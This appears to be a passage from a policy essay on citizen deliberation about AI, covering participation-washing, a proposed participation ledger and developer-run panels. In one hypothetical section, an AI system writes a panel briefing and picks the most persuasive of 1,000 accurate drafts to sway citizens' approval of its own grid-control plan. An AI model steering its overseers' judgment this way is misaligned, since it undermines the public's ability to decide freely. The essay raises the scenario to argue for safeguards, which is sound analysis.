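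Unsurprisingly, participants mostly gave conditional support. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports that a recurring theme of two earlier forums was that people were open to various uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed. British panels on single technologies reached much the same conclusion for years.

Unlike a research council, a developer decides which products it releases and when, so it could act on participants' objections to a release. The developer might reply that a rival would release a similar system anyway, which is a serious argument that participants could hear and weigh.

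Many Americans might choose a pause if a forum offered it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could come first. Discussion might change their minds, but organisers can't learn whether it does if a pause is never an option. The question is also open within the industry. In June 2026 Anthropic planned discussions on how developers might slow down or pause. According to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026), it would invite policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies, but the list did not include panels of ordinary citizens.

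### Participation-washing

Critics call it participation-washing when someone presents a project as participatory but gives participants little or no power over it. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of this in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first published in 2020. They pointed out that huge numbers of people already take part in AI by labelling data and correcting errors, without any say in the result. Adding a consultation to such a system may make it look fairer without changing who controls it.

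Later work found the same problem elsewhere. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) reviewed research on AI in newsrooms and concluded that participation can share authority but can also be a token gesture that leaves power relations intact. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites a survey of more than 80 papers, which found that most projects only consulted people.

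Pandey and Saxena argue that years of criticism have changed so little because of how agencies document consultation. An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it records attendance, coded comments and completed steps. A request for a clearer notice fits easily into such a record, but a demand not to use the system at all, or an account of years of mistreatment by the same agency, does not. The agency can then truthfully report that it listened, although the objections that would have constrained it most have disappeared from the record. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and think it occurs whether or not officials act in good faith.

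Their evidence is 22 documents from three American cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses software to help screen reports of child neglect, they find that procurement and design closed off the important choices before public engagement began. In Detroit, a fully documented process on police surveillance changed nothing. Oakland did better with an ordinance that gives residents a role when the police acquire surveillance technology, but organisers immediately saw its exception for urgent circumstances as a loophole.

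The argument fits the Dutch nanotechnology dialogue, whose reporting form left little room for findings. It also fits the core version of OpenAI's criteria, though Pandey and Saxena studied public agencies, not companies. But official documents cannot show what an official heard informally and later acted on. The theory may also be hard to disprove. Pandey and Saxena say Oakland's partial success shows the trap moving to another part of the institution, and so does not count against the theory. If the theory can account for both failure and success in this way, they need to explain more clearly what would refute it.

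### A ledger for contributions

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger" that would give each contribution a permanent identifier and link it to any change it caused in the AI system. Each change would come with a test that anyone with access could run before and after the change, and on every later version of the system.

For example, participants in the shared forum wanted users to approve an agent's final action. The ledger would record who asked for this and which setting the company changed in response. The test might consist of 100 simulated purchases in which the agent has to stop and ask. If a new version of the agent stopped only 80 times, the company and anyone else who could run the test would know that the company had broken its commitment. This would be much better than a statement that the findings informed product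 decisions.

The proposal also includes "capability vouchers", which would let authorised community representatives restrict or pause particular functions, and credits to pay people whose tests remain useful. Mushkani derived the proposal from the documents of four urban AI projects and checked only that the basic data format works, so nobody yet knows whether a company would keep such a ledger honestly.

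Pandey and Saxena's argument suggests a weakness in the ledger, because someone who says "do not release this" hasn't proposed a change that it could link to a test. The ledger could still record the demand and the company's reason for refusing it. The power to pause would go further, but it applies only within limits the adopting organisation has accepted. A developer could therefore keep perfect records of minor improvements while leaving release decisions outside the system.

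### The developers' case

Developers have two good arguments for organising public deliberation themselves. Only they can put the results into a model, as Anthropic did with its public constitution. And when they started, no public body was asking large numbers of people how chatbots should behave. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, told Democracy Technologies that as far as he knew no company had used this form of deliberation before. Meta could have commissioned private market research and published nothing.

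The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* adds that companies are already deploying agents, so somebody is settling these questions whether or not the public is involved. Despite her criticism, Landemore similarly argues that only the big AI platforms can reach hundreds of millions of people quickly. She wants them to run a first global consultation, which slower citizens' assemblies could then correct.

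The first argument, that only a developer can change its model, does not rule out having somebody else choose the question, write the briefing and run the panel. For example, only the South Korean government could cancel its reactors, but it let a separate committee organise the panel and then followed the panel's verdict.

The second argument is getting weaker. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI and approved 35 recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The county was also a sponsor with a stake in the outcome, and it could not have rewritten OpenAI's Model Spec, but the case shows that a public body can ask residents what they think about AI. The gap remains at the national level. Austin describes a safety body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting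 up with their own money, and objects that no regulator backs it as the Securities and Exchange Commission backs the financial industry's self-regulator.

### A panel on a developer's own plan

An AI developer may one day ask citizens to judge a large plan, possibly one that its own AI system drew up. The earlier cases offer only indirect evidence of how this would go, because they mostly involved ministries and human-written briefings.

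Suppose an AI system designs a plan for AI agents to run a region's electricity grid and also writes the briefing for 50 citizens. The developer asks the citizens whether the agents should take over at once, in stages, or with an engineer who can override them. All three options put the agents in charge, so a participant who wants engineers to keep running the grid has no way to say so, like the panel members who preferred mechanical hoes to GM beet.

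Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 citizens who would select three constitutions for AI but not draft any. AI developers would supply some of the candidates, and experts in government and industry would compile the council's training materials.

An accurate briefing can still favour the sponsor, as selective testing did in the persuasion model, and an AI system can search for the most favourable one with little effort. Suppose that accurate briefings on the grid plan would win 40% approval on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points between briefings. If a team writes three and picks the most persuasive, expected approval is about 44%. If an AI system writes 1,000 and picks the most persuasive, expected approval is about 56%, which turns a defeat into a majority without any false statements. These figures assume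 that approval follows a bell curve and that the team and the system predict perfectly how each draft would do. If the system's predictions had a correlation of only 0.5 with the real effects, expected approval would be about 48%.

OpenAI has used a model to propose changes to its Model Spec, test them and keep those that brought it closer to the public's rankings. A developer could instead use the same method to find the briefing that brings the public closest to its plan. There is no sign that any has done so.

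A log of edits might have exposed the changes to the nuclear handouts, but it would not reveal this search through drafts, because the chosen draft might need no edits. The developer would also have to publish its instructions to the system, the number of drafts and the rule for choosing among them.

Another safeguard would be to give human opponents full access to the plan, and money to study it, so that they can write the case against it. They would be a safer choice than a second AI system, because a second source helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first, and two AI models might well miss the same objection. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that the answers of 25 leading models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in an 88-country survey, and tended to cover a narrower range of moral views than people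 around the world hold. It would also be safer to use an organiser that the developer had not hired.

The developer's own tests of the plan need the same caution. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company or government if the developers engage them and define the risk thresholds. Citizens on a panel would have the same reason for doubt.

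An AI system could also make the panel better informed by answering each participant's questions in their own language and explaining the opponents' case as patiently as the developer's. Its effect would depend heavily on who instructs it. Organisers could test this by giving some panels a system briefed by the developer and others a system briefed jointly by the developer and its opponents.

Citizens could also meet before a plan exists. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance within which officials may act quickly, and later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. For the grid, citizens would decide which controls must stay with engineers before being asked to approve a finished design.

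### Votes that developers did not arrange

Voters can also judge AI in elections, which developers do not organise. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite an exit poll from the November 2026 midterms in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Companies can campaign in an election, but they cannot review the results internally and choose which parts to adopt.

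Elections lack some of the forums' strengths. Nobody has to give voters balanced information or time with experts, and a vote for a candidate cannot express a condition such as "yes, if the company pays for its own power lines". A voter worried about their electricity bill could count data centres as a major factor in their vote without having any view on AI. The poll gives the new Congress a reason to act, but it does not show what those voters wanted it to do.

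Disputes over where to build data centres give residents a more specific decision to contest. According to Pandey and Saxena, some jurisdictions have responded to organised resistance to AI infrastructure by tightening their requirements for public input, while others have moved to override local review. Residents can therefore lose their say even when no developer runs the process.
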